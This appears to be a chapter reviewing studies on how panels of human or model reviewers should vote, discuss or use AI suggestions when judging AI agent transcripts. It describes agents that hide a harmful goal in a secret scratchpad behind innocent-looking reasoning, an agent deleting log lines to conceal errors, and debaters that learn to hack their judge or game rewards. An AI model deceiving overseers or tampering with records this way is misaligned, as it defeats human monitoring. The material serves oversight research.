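Some developers may hope that showing reviewers suggestions from several models will keep them from anchoring on one. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people in Japan advice from one, three or five AI advisers on 50 cases. Each participant did one task, predicting a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. They answered privately, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, then answered again. The main experiment and a later test of human-like advisers had 348 participants in total. Every adviser was right on exactly 70% of the cases, but they were wrong on different ones.

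Three advisers led to more accurate final answers than one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Giving three advisers names, faces and a chatty style made no difference to accuracy.

The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the advice switched to it. Where there were three advisers, the advice means the majority's answer.

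| Advice | Income: right / wrong advice | Reoffending: right / wrong advice | Dating: right / wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 59% / 51% | 36% / 27% | 42% / 44% |
| Three advisers, split two to one | 46% / 40% | 31% / 25% | 37% / 35% |
| Three advisers, unanimous | 90% / 79% | 54% / 58% | 59% / 68% |

People responded strongly to whether the advisers agreed, but much less to whether the advice was right. On the income task, people gave up their own correct answer 79% of the time when the panel was unanimously wrong, compared with 40% when one adviser dissented. The figures for unanimous wrong panels come from few cases per person, so the apparent preference for wrong advice on the other two tasks may be chance. A single dissenter had a less consistent effect when there were five advisers.

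Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time and err independently will be right 93% of the times they all agree. If they always err together, they will be right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba used simple statistical models chosen to make different predictions, with GPT-4o writing the explanations. Language models tend to have more in common than those models. When Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 re-judge the TREC disagreements, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original human judges on sentences first judged from scratch. Three language models that label a transcript clean may therefore sway reviewers much more than their agreement justifies.

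### Judging before the suggestion appears

The simplest remedy is to ask reviewers for their verdict before showing them the model's. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first and still abandoned many correct answers. The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so writing down an answer may have protected people somewhat, but it clearly doesn't protect them completely.

The developer can still use the first verdict, as with a vote before a discussion. On items with known answers, the developer can also compare it with the final verdict to see how often a suggestion turns a right answer into a wrong one. But the reviewer has to do the whole job before getting any help, so this remedy removes most of the time savings a suggestion might bring.

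### Hiding the suggestion

A company can also hide the model's label from reviewers and add it to the votes afterwards. In the example of five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the best way to include an independent model that is right 85% of the time is to let it decide the three-to-two splits. The combined verdict is then right 95.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when all the reviewers see the suggestion first. If the model is right 95% of the time, hiding its label raises the verdict's accuracy from 95.5% to 98.0%. The advantage shrinks if the same things, such as an agent's confident final message, mislead both the model and the reviewers.

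Hiding the model's suggestion from some reviewers, chosen at random for each item, would directly measure how much it influences verdicts. If reviewers who see the suggestion clear 95% of transcripts and the others clear 85% of the same ones, the suggestion is changing verdicts. Schroeder and colleagues could detect the shift in labels only because they had a control group. A developer who wants to score a model should use labels from reviewers who saw no suggestion from that model or a closely related one.

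A flag from an automated monitor is a suggestion too. People who review only flagged transcripts know that a model found each one suspicious, even if they can't see its reasons. Mixing in some unflagged transcripts, without marking which they are, would weaken that cue and also test whether the monitor misses transcripts it should flag.

### An AI devil's advocate

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that when a person takes this role, their objections lack authenticity and they risk losing the group's acceptance. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so it might fill the role more easily.

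*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, again predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Everyone made a private prediction, saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and then voted again, and the majority vote became the group's answer. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the model's training data. In the experiment, the model was right on 37.5% of the profiles of such defendants and 62.5% of the others.

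Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 argued against either the AI model's prediction or the group's initial majority. It either asked three critical questions at the start or took part throughout, replying to members who defended the position it opposed.

Only the advocate that argued against the AI model throughout the discussion improved accuracy significantly, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared four kinds of advocate with the control groups, and one could have reached significance by chance. None of the four significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendant the AI model had seen in training, whereas a devil's advocate is most needed for cases unlike a model's training data.

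Groups with the most successful advocate talked more, but their members rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than the control groups did. Some people also got tired of an advocate that repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had. GPT-3.5 is old, and a current model would probably argue better. But the advocate's instructions were to oppose the prediction whether or not it was wrong, and it had no information about the gap in the training data. An advocate in transcript reviews would need access to the files to open the log at step 412 and quote what the agent deleted.

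*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the advocate to protect people who already disagree. A member privately sends the advocate an objection, which it rewords and presents to the group as its own. If nobody sends one, it makes up a counterargument. The paper doesn't test this design. Mara's colleagues couldn't tell her disguised objection from a routine one that the software had invented, so they might ignore both. Quoting the relevant line of the log would solve this.

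### When help is worth the lost independence

Suggestions do less harm when only one person labels each item, because there is no panel whose members need to judge independently. If the model is more accurate than the reviewer, its suggestions will usually improve the reviewer's labels. Showing them could suit a large set of routine safety labels, but it is riskier for preferences used in training. If reviewers lean towards a model's choice between two answers, the reward model will be trained partly on that model's choices, recorded as human preferences.

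For a panel, a developer can compare the gain on items where the model is right with the loss on items where it is wrong. Let m be the share of items it gets right, g the increase in the panel's accuracy on those items, and l the decrease on the rest. If a mistake on the second kind of item costs c times as much as one on the first, showing the suggestion pays only when

m × g > c × (1 − m) × l

In the example of five reviewers and a model that is right 95% of the time, g is 5.3 percentage points and l is 75. The suggestion is worth showing only if c is below about 1.35. A company that asks people to catch a model's rare but serious mistakes will usually set c much higher. It can estimate g and l by testing panels with and without the suggestion on items with known answers, including plenty where the model is wrong.

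Reviewers may benefit more from a tool that points to evidence than from one that gives a verdict. The TREC judges who missed a supporting sentence might have found it if the software had highlighted it, and all five reviewers of the database agent could have checked step 412 if a monitor had listed the steps that changed the log. This needs testing, because the redesigned agent transcript display described earlier made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. Highlights can also draw a whole panel's attention away from the step that matters, so at least one reviewer should read the transcript without them.

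## Direct comparisons on judging AI systems

Few experiments have compared voting with discussion for judging AI output, and most of those used models as the reviewers. In the main experiment with human reviewers, Carro and colleagues asked participants to judge arguments between two models. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had small models read records of an agent's work. Both papers appeared in autumn 2026, and at first sight their findings conflict on whether discussion helps.

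### AI debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a reviewer decides which is right. In the database example, one model would argue that the agent tampered with its log and the other that it didn't. If the first model quoted step 412, the five reviewers could check that step without searching the whole transcript.

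Training AI models through debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, training models to win debates should also train them to be truthful. But a model may instead learn what false arguments its judge tends to believe, which researchers call judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments in which a weaker model judged debates between stronger ones during training. Debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, but the researchers still expect debaters to hack the judge unless the rules restrict what they can do.

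Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the reviewer can ask it questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on 68 people who judged claims about Covid-19, half with mainstream views on the subject and half sceptical. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The Brier score of people's final confidence, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Reporting 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy result.

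Debate helps some judges but not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a version in which a model judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Weak judges may do better with a cooperative format than with debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step before a third model judged the result. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for the two stronger judges. The comparison used only one pair of advising models.

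In all of these experiments, each reviewer judged alone. A company that uses AI debate still has to decide whether several reviewers should vote on the winner independently or discuss it first.

### People who read a debate and then voted or talked

Carro and colleagues analysed responses from 507 people they recruited online. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For one question, participants chose between two accounts of American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The correct account was that the United States banned the flights and so held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for research into them and gave up because they weren't viable.

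Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Participants chose an answer and stated their confidence both before and after reading the debate. At the start, they also said whether they believed anyone had developed a working supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, so many participants started with a belief that favoured the wrong answer.

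Some participants stopped after their second answer. Others joined an online chat room with either one to three other participants or two language models, one arguing for each answer. These participants then answered a third time, individually. Only the model panels described below had to reach a consensus.

After the experiment, the researchers simulated group votes by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and working out how each group would have voted. Some of these participants had gone on to discuss the question, but the votes used the answers they gave before talking.

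| Procedure | Right before the debate | Right after reading it | Right after talking | Scored per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | | person |
| Majority vote (72 groups of three) | 43.1% | 62.5% | | group |
| Confidence-weighted vote (same 72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | | group |
| Discussion with other people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | person |
| Discussion with two language models (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | person |

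In the paper's summary, weighted voting is the most accurate group procedure, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. This gain of about 20 percentage points can't be compared directly with the one-point loss for discussion, because the gain is measured from before the debate to after it, while the loss covers only the conversation. People in the discussion groups had already gained 11 points by reading the debate. In the end, the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and people who had talked were right 62.2%.

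Majority voting also makes the effect of reading the debate look larger, because it amplifies whichever way most people lean. Of the 216 people in the voting groups, 43 switched to the right answer after reading the debate and 15 switched away from it. Individual accuracy therefore rose by 13 percentage points, while the accuracy of the majority votes rose by 19. Voting made the groups less accurate than their typical member before the debate, when most people leaned toward the wrong answer, and more accurate afterwards, when most leaned toward the right one.

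Across the three experiments that supplied the voting groups, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after reading the debate. If three such people err independently, Condorcet's formula gives their majority a 62.8% chance of being right, which almost exactly matches the observed result. By this rough estimate, voting alone raised accuracy by about four percentage points, without the voters having to meet.

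The scoring slightly favours voting because the vote combines three people's answers, while the discussion figure measures the accuracy of individuals. A majority vote in each chat room after the discussion might have scored above 62.2%, though perhaps not by much, since people who have just talked to each other tend to make the same mistakes. A fairer comparison would take a majority vote in each room before the discussion and another after it.

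Talking changed few people's minds. Of the 127 people who discussed the question with other people, six switched to the right answer and seven away from it. The effect of talking on accuracy could be anything from a loss of about six percentage points to a gain of about five, even before allowing for the influence that people in the same room had on each other. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect in either direction, but not a modest one. Among those who talked to language models, nine people switched to the right answer and six away from it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

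Average confidence rose during the conversations, from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100 among those who talked to other people and from 71.1 to 76.1 among those who talked to models, but accuracy did not improve significantly in either group. A developer who wants to weight votes by confidence should probably record it before the discussion.

### How much to trust the weighted vote

After a debate, more confident judgments were more often right, which is why weighting votes by confidence might improve the result. In the main debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 hardly improved accuracy and left only 27.6% of the judgments. However, the weighted vote was correct in only two more of the 72 groups than the plain majority (47 against 45), so the experiment is weak evidence that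 weighting helps.

Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, where a single model argued for one answer, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Reviewers who have read only an agent's own explanation of what it did are closer to this situation than to a debate, and a confidence-weighted vote would give the most weight to those the agent had convinced.

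Voting did little to help groups in which most members started with the same false belief. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time when most members had begun with the true general belief, but only 42% of the time when most had begun with the false one. That was a large improvement on 19% before the debate, but still worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Even in the overall results, people were far from reliable. Of the 92 people who judged alone, 53 answered correctly, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The experiment is good evidence that debate moved people toward the right answers, but much weaker evidence about which group format a company should use, because voting and discussion produced such similar results.

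### Panels of models with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues also used models as reviewers. Most of the larger models usually answered correctly before reading anything; Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 85% of the time. To test whether debate could correct mistakes, the researchers instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief, as if they had told it beforehand that supersonic aircraft don't exist.

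They then built panels of three or seven models. Half of the panels had a majority with true beliefs, and the other half had a majority with false beliefs. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. For the mixed panels, they drew on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and gave each one a made-up demographic profile. In the discussions, the models shared their main points, replied to each other and then gave a final verdict.

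| Panel of models | Right after reading the debate | Right after talking | Scored per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 53.8% | | panel |
| Three copies, forced consensus | 49.0% | 44.0% | panel |
| Three copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.0% | model |
| Seven copies, free discussion | 50.9% | 48.1% | model |
| Three mixed models, free discussion | 59.5% | 63.1% | model |
| Seven mixed models, free discussion | 58.3% | 64.3% | model |

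Many of these figures are near 50% because of how the researchers composed the panels. For example, the majority vote of three copies was right 95% of the time when most of them had the true belief and 12% of the time when most had the false one, which averages to 54%. The comparison therefore tests whether a format can overcome a false belief that most members share, which is only part of what a company wants from a panel.

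Forced consensus did worst. Under that rule, 24 panels that had leaned towards the right answer failed to reach it, and only five moved the other way. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it couldn't agree, which happened in about 16 of the 386 panels. Some of the 24 may therefore have had one member who held out, rather than models that talked each other into a mistake. A deadlock is still a failure for a company that needs a verdict, but the company could easily fix it by sending those cases to someone else.

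Voting panels ended ten points more accurate than panels forced to reach consensus, but about half of that gap existed before the discussions began. At that point, the majority was right 53.8% of the time in the voting panels and 49.0% in the consensus panels. The panels had the same make-up, but the models in the voting runs kept more of their correct answers while reading the debate.

The evidence of conformity is stronger. In panels of three copies, models in the minority changed their answer during free discussion 25% of the time, and models in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority models changed 54% of the time and majority models 5%. A split panel can't agree unless some models change their answers, so the consensus rule explains part of the increase among minority models. But even without that rule, they changed their answers much more often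 than majority models did.

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive than right ones in the identical panels. Among three copies, minority models gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and adopted one 18% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each model was also told to answer from its assigned belief but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first half of its instructions rather than finding the other models' arguments weak.

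### What mixed panels gained

Discussion raised the accuracy of the seven-model mixed panels by a statistically significant six points, and probably helped the three-model panels too. Half of the six-point gain only made up for an earlier drop, because the models in the seven-model panels had been right 61.3% of the time before reading the debate and 58.3% after it. During discussion in these panels, models in the minority switched to the right answer 28% of the time and away from it 11% of the time.

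It isn't clear that variety caused the improvement. The mixed panels differed from the identical ones in both their models and their demographic profiles, and they started out more accurate. Models in the mixed panels were also the least likely to adopt the false beliefs they were told to hold. A model that still answered correctly could explain the right answer to the others, so the mixed panels may have done better partly because more of their members knew the answer.

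The experiment also left out the obvious alternative, a vote within the mixed panels. If seven reviewers are each right 58.3% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 68% of the time, which is more often than individual models were right after discussion. These models shared false beliefs, so their mistakes were not independent and a real vote would have been right less than 68% of the time. But we can't tell whether it would have done worse than discussion.

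Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges performed little or no better than its best member. Nine reviewers whose errors correlate at about 0.44 count as two under the formula for the effective number of reviewers. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using the Dawid–Skene method, recovered at most 11% of what the panel had lost through shared errors, even when the researchers could use the correct answers to set the weights.

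### Three small models and an agent's hidden goal

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to reviewing agents. Three small, cheap models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) each reviewed 50 transcripts of an agent doing office tasks. In 25 of them, the agent was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, which it planned in a scratchpad while displaying innocent-looking reasoning. The reviewers could see the displayed reasoning and the agent's tool use, but not the scratchpad.

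The procedure followed the three stages that Navajas and colleagues had used with people in Buenos Aires. First, each model independently scored the agent's behaviour from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certain misconduct). Groups with one model from each company then met in a simulated chat room, where they exchanged messages of about seven words and tried to agree on a score. Finally, each model gave a private score again. The researchers repeated this with six groups per transcript.

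On 19 of the 25 transcripts with hidden misconduct, the groups' agreed scores were closer to the truth than the average of the separate scores. Even a short message can pass on evidence, such as "deleted error lines at step 412".

On guilty transcripts alone, however, a group can improve its Brier score just by becoming more suspicious of everything. If we read a rating of 6 out of 10 as a 60% probability of guilt, a group that moves from 6 to 7 on a guilty transcript improves its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. If it also moves from 2 to 3 on an innocent transcript, that Brier score worsens from 0.04 to 0.09. Adding one point to every rating would produce both changes without any discussion. To know whether the groups got better at telling guilty agents from innocent ones, we need the results for both kinds of transcript.

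The researchers left the 25 harmless transcripts out of the main analysis because the models judged them so easily. No individual score exceeded 5, and the highest average for any of these transcripts was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after it. The small difference is some evidence that discussion didn't make the models much more suspicious in general, but it comes from only the most suspicious-looking harmless transcript. The researchers conclude that discussion improved detection "at no cost in false alarms", which is true of these transcripts at any sensible threshold. But a company's monitors would also see agents that delete old files for a good reason or rerun a check after fixing a real bug. Discussion might raise false alarms on cases like those, and the experiment included too few of them to tell.

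The benefit also depends on how a company uses the scores. If it investigates every transcript that scores above 5, raising a guilty transcript's score from 4 to 6 catches the agent, but raising it from 6 to 7 changes nothing. The paper reports the improvement in average error but not how many guilty transcripts crossed any particular threshold, so we can't tell how many more agents a company would have caught.

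One good model might have done as well as the group. Anthropic's model alone had a lower average error than the groups on the 25 guilty transcripts, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the model was more accurate on only 12 of them. In the paper's other three tasks, the best single model was significantly more accurate than the groups. Google's model was the best at counting disks in a jar and forecasting World Cup results, but the worst at spotting misconduct. A company that can't test its models on known cases may therefore be safer using a group than guessing which model to trust.

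The researchers also tried groups of three copies of the same model on two of the other tasks, estimating the disks in the jar and rating 20 submissions to a machine-learning conference. These groups did not gain from discussion in either task. This agrees with Carro and colleagues' results for identical panels, but nobody repeated the test on the agent transcripts. Copies that picked out different steps in a long transcript might have had more information to exchange than copies looking at the same photograph.

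### Votes and discussion among models on test questions

Researchers have more often compared voting and discussion by having models answer test questions. They usually call the discussions "multi-agent debate", although the models don't argue for assigned sides as they would in an AI debate. These experiments test procedures for groups of models, so they don't show whether people should vote or talk. Few of them involve judging what an AI system did.

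In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions separately and then discuss them. With one model, the majority vote on the separate answers was right 76.9% of the time on average over seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best form of discussion. With another model, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. Most of the improvement that people credit to discussion among models therefore seems to come from combining several answers.

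The paper gives a mathematical reason, treating each copy's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer. Suppose a copy starts with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads one answer from each of five copies with the same beliefs and adds a point for each answer. On average, three of the five answers are right, which brings the tally to nine points against six, or 60% again. Belief in the right answer can rise or fall in a particular conversation, but on average it doesn't change.

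The result depends on the copies counting each other's answers without learning from the reasons behind them. It describes herding well, but it leaves out what Mara could contribute by showing her colleagues the deleted lines. Models from different companies may also have more to learn from each other than the theory's identical copies do.

One of the seven tests concerns AI behaviour. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, the kind of judgment developers use in RLHF. The majority vote was right 48.7% of the time with one model and 49.7% with the other, while different forms of discussion scored between 44% and 54%. Guessing would get 50%, so these models were too weak at the task for the test to show which format is better.

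*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of ending a discussion. Three copies of Llama 3, each playing a different expert, discussed a question and then either voted or continued until enough of them agreed. Voting did better on reasoning tests, by 13.2 points on average, and consensus did better on knowledge tests, by 2.8. But the copies voted after at least three rounds of discussion, so their votes weren't independent.

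The 13-point lead also depends heavily on the task. It is the average of leads of 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. On the mysteries, the small model often failed to follow its instructions when it had to reach a consensus. A larger version of the same model followed them, and the big gap disappeared. On reading comprehension, consensus did better than voting when the passage didn't contain an answer. That might appeal to a company that wants its reviewers to say "cannot tell" more often, though a result from reading tests may well not hold for transcripts.

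The results from having the models work separately first are more useful for designing a panel. Making each model draft its own answer before the discussion improved accuracy by 3.3% on the multi-step questions. Letting the models see each other's latest answers but not talk freely improved it by 7.4%. Extra rounds of discussion before a vote made accuracy slightly worse. These results are consistent with the case for writing down a judgment before hearing anyone else's, although they come from models that tended strongly to agree with whoever spoke first.

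*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. Five small models each drafted an answer to 270 questions. In the baseline method, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. In the most elaborate alternative, models defended the drafts against each other before GPT-4o chose a winner. The baseline won 82.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best discussion method.

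GPT-4o alone chose the baseline's answer, without a vote, so this result isn't evidence for voting. The same model then judged which method had done best, so it may have favoured answers that matched its own preferences. When a different model repeated the judging, it agreed with GPT-4o in only 68% of cases. The four methods' published win rates also add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of one set of questions rather than results of separate head-to-head contests. The experiment gives developers a reason to try one capable judge before building a complicated discussion among weak ones, but it provides little evidence about how several reviewers should combine their judgments.

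### Why the results point in different directions

The two 2026 papers agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, discussion helped panels of different models but not panels of identical ones. The remaining differences come largely from what the researchers asked the panels for and how they scored the answers.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues used scores, which can improve a little at a time. If three models give a guilty agent 6, 6 and 8, and then agree on 8 after talking, their average rises from 6.7 to 8 and the Brier score improves from 0.11 to 0.04. If the same models had answered yes or no, with anything above 5 counting as yes, all three would have been right both before and after talking. Carro and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, so a conversation helped only if it changed a wrong answer to a right one.

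The instructed beliefs also matter, because when models drift towards their majority, discussion helps panels whose majority is right and harms the others. Among Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies, free discussion raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.7% where true beliefs were in the majority, and lowered it from 34.2% to 31.3% where false ones were. There were equal numbers of both kinds of panel, so the changes roughly cancelled out. The models in the misconduct experiment had no assigned belief to defend. If most of them already leaned the right way on most transcripts, the same drift would have made discussion look beneficial.

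Neither explanation applies to the people, who had no instructed beliefs and were as varied as any group of strangers, but gained nothing measurable from talking. They most likely had little to tell each other, because everyone in a chat room had read the same debate of about 600 words, in which two capable models had already made the case for each side. Discussion might help more with an agent's transcript, where one reader may notice something that the others skimmed, but no published experiment seems to have tested people on that task in both formats. When reviewers have all read the same short exchange, a company can probably count their votes without holding a discussion.

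## Which format catches failures that few reviewers notice

Most reviewers working alone miss a subtle failure, so a majority vote will usually approve the item. To catch the failure, one reviewer has to notice it and another has to believe them. A format can be good at one step and bad at the other. Most of the relevant experiments come from software engineering, medicine and psychology.

### How many flags it takes

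Suppose a company has 10,000 agent transcripts, 100 of which contain a flaw, and five reviewers read each one separately. Each reviewer independently notices a flaw 20% of the time, as in the earlier example of the deleted log lines. Requiring a majority to flag a transcript then catches 5.8% of flaws, while acting on any one flag catches 67.2%. If each reviewer also wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, 9.6% of the clean ones will get at least one flag.

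| What the company acts on | Flawed transcripts caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more flags (a majority) | 6 | 1 |
| Two or more flags | 26 | 38 |
| Any one flag | 67 | 951 |
| Any one flag, then a discussion that confirms 90% of real flaws and dismisses 95% of false alarms | 60 | 48 |
| The same, but the discussion confirms only 40% of real flaws | 27 | 48 |

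In the first three rows, the same people make the same judgments and only the aggregation rule changes, yet the number of flaws caught goes from 6 to 67. The example is invented, but the experiments that compared voting with discussion found nothing close to an elevenfold difference.

The one-flag rule leaves the company with 1,018 flagged transcripts, of which only one in 15 has a flaw. Discussion could sort the real flaws from the false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the real flaws and dismissed 95% of the false alarms, the company would have a manageable list of about 60 real flaws and 48 false alarms. But those rates are assumptions, and experiments would have to measure them for people reviewing AI behaviour. If discussion confirmed only 40% of the real flaws, the company would do about as well by skipping the meetings and requiring two flags.

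Even at the assumed rates, discussion dismisses about seven real flaws to avoid 904 unnecessary investigations. That is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is less than about 130 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. Discussion also takes longer. If all five reviewers discuss each flagged transcript for ten minutes, they use 849 hours of reviewer time, compared with 170 if one person checks each flag for ten minutes.

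The one-flag rule catches fewer flaws if reviewers tend to miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing each of half the flaws, and no chance of noticing the rest. Each reviewer still notices 20% of all flaws on average, but the one-flag rule now catches 46% instead of 67%, because no rule for combining flags can catch the half that nobody notices. The majority rule improves from 5.8% to 16%, because reviewers' flags now fall on the same items more often.

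### Searching separately or in a meeting

Software engineers have studied a similar search problem for decades. In a software inspection, a small team looks for faults in a program or a design document, first individually and then usually in a meeting. Like a transcript, the material is long and technical, and nobody has marked where the faults are.

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues (1995), in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, describe two AT&T studies with different results on how much inspection meetings add. Votta (1993), in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?*, found that teams in 20 design inspections first discovered only about 5% of the faults at the meeting. In a later study of more than 100 code inspections, the figure was 33%. Teams found nothing new at many of those meetings, but at some the figure was as high as 80%.

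Differences in how people prepared may explain part of the gap. Some developers looked for faults before the meeting, while others only familiarised themselves with the code beforehand and looked for faults during the meeting. For 40% of the code inspections, the researchers could check when people had found the new faults. Only 30% of those faults came up during or just after a visible discussion. In the other cases, people may have benefited from a second look, although something said early in a meeting can also help a reviewer spot a fault much later.

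McCarthy and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which some teams inspected a document a second time without meeting. Teams of three inspected two requirements documents, which had 42 and 26 known faults that the researchers had not planted. Each inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours. Some teams read only to prepare in the first phase, then searched for faults in a meeting. Others searched alone and then met. The rest searched alone in both phases.

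Adam Porter's summary, on a University of Maryland page, describes two runs, the first with 21 graduate students and the second with 27 professional developers. The teams that never met found more faults, and Porter attributes their lead entirely to the new faults they found in the second phase. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998), Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment with 24 groups of three, found that meetings took more effort without uncovering more faults. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, Bruce Hungerford's survey of the research found that inspection meetings delayed projects by two weeks on average because people had trouble coordinating.

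Porter's experiment also used different aggregation rules for teams that met and teams that didn't. The researchers counted every fault that any member had written down if the team never met, which is the one-flag rule. For teams that met, they counted only the faults on the joint form, so a fault that one member had found didn't count if the team left it off. Porter's explanation suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the difference in results, but it may have contributed.

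These results suggest that a company with another hour of everyone's time would find more flaws by asking for a second separate reading than by holding a meeting. But the software teams were looking for dozens of unintentional mistakes in each document. A transcript may contain only one fault, or none, and the agent that produced it may benefit if nobody finds it.

An experiment on machine-written text seems to favour discussion. In *Does Human Collaboration Enhance the Accuracy of Identifying LLM-Generated Deepfake Texts?*, Uchendu, Lee and colleagues (2023) replaced one paragraph in each of 50 three-paragraph news articles with text from GPT-2, an early language model. Eighteen people with writing expertise first tried to pick the replaced paragraph alone and were right 56.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then worked in groups of three on video calls, and accuracy rose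 to 68.9%.

Uchendu and colleagues did not report how well a vote would have done. If three people are each right 56.1% of the time, err independently, and split their wrong answers evenly between the other two paragraphs, their most popular answer is right about 64.5% of the time. This assumes a random pick when all three differ. By this estimate, combining three opinions without discussion could account for roughly two-thirds of the gain. The experts also had a second chance at the task when they met, which may explain some of the rest.

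Non-experts gained less. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site who saw earlier workers' choices but couldn't talk to them were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for workers who didn't see them (p = 0.054). The non-experts differed from the experts in skill, pay and format, so the study can't show that live discussion caused the experts' larger gain. In a follow-up, *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025), groups again beat individuals, but adding a chatbot that encouraged deliberation didn't substantially improve accuracy further.

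The task also left out the hardest part of screening, which is deciding whether anything is wrong. Readers knew that every article contained exactly one machine-written paragraph, so they could find it by ruling out the other two. Somebody reviewing 10,000 transcripts doesn't know in advance whether a given transcript contains a failure.

### Failures that the record doesn't show

More searching won't help if the evidence isn't in the material. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested this with AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The test had 60 items, each containing a harmful request, such as how to smuggle drugs, and the model's complete reasoning. Seven computer science graduate students read these and predicted whether the model's answer would be safe (usually a refusal) or unsafe. One group could first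 study 100 correctly labelled examples, while the other got only instructions.

The students who had the examples scored an average F1 of 0.52, and those without scored 0.57. F1 combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of answers a student predicted to be safe that really were safe, and recall, R, is the share of the safe answers that the student identified. The formula is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

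Chan and colleagues calculated F1 for the "safe" category, so the score of 0.52 out of 1 measures how well people identified safe answers, not the share of unsafe answers they caught. Suppose 15 of the 60 answers are safe, and a student predicts that 15 are safe but is right about only eight of them. Precision and recall are both 8/15, so F1 is 0.53. The student still identifies 38 of the 45 unsafe answers and is right 77% of the time overall.

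Accuracy was 76% with the examples and 78% without. These results may be no better than the F1 scores, because up to 75% of the answers in the study's datasets were unsafe, and with that mix a student could score 75% by predicting "unsafe" every time. The difference between the two groups is too small to mean much with seven people, but there is no sign that the examples helped. In interviews, students said that the reasoning rarely showed whether the answer would be safe. A model could write that a request was illegal and then answer it anyway. Some students relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning, which didn't reliably predict the outcome.

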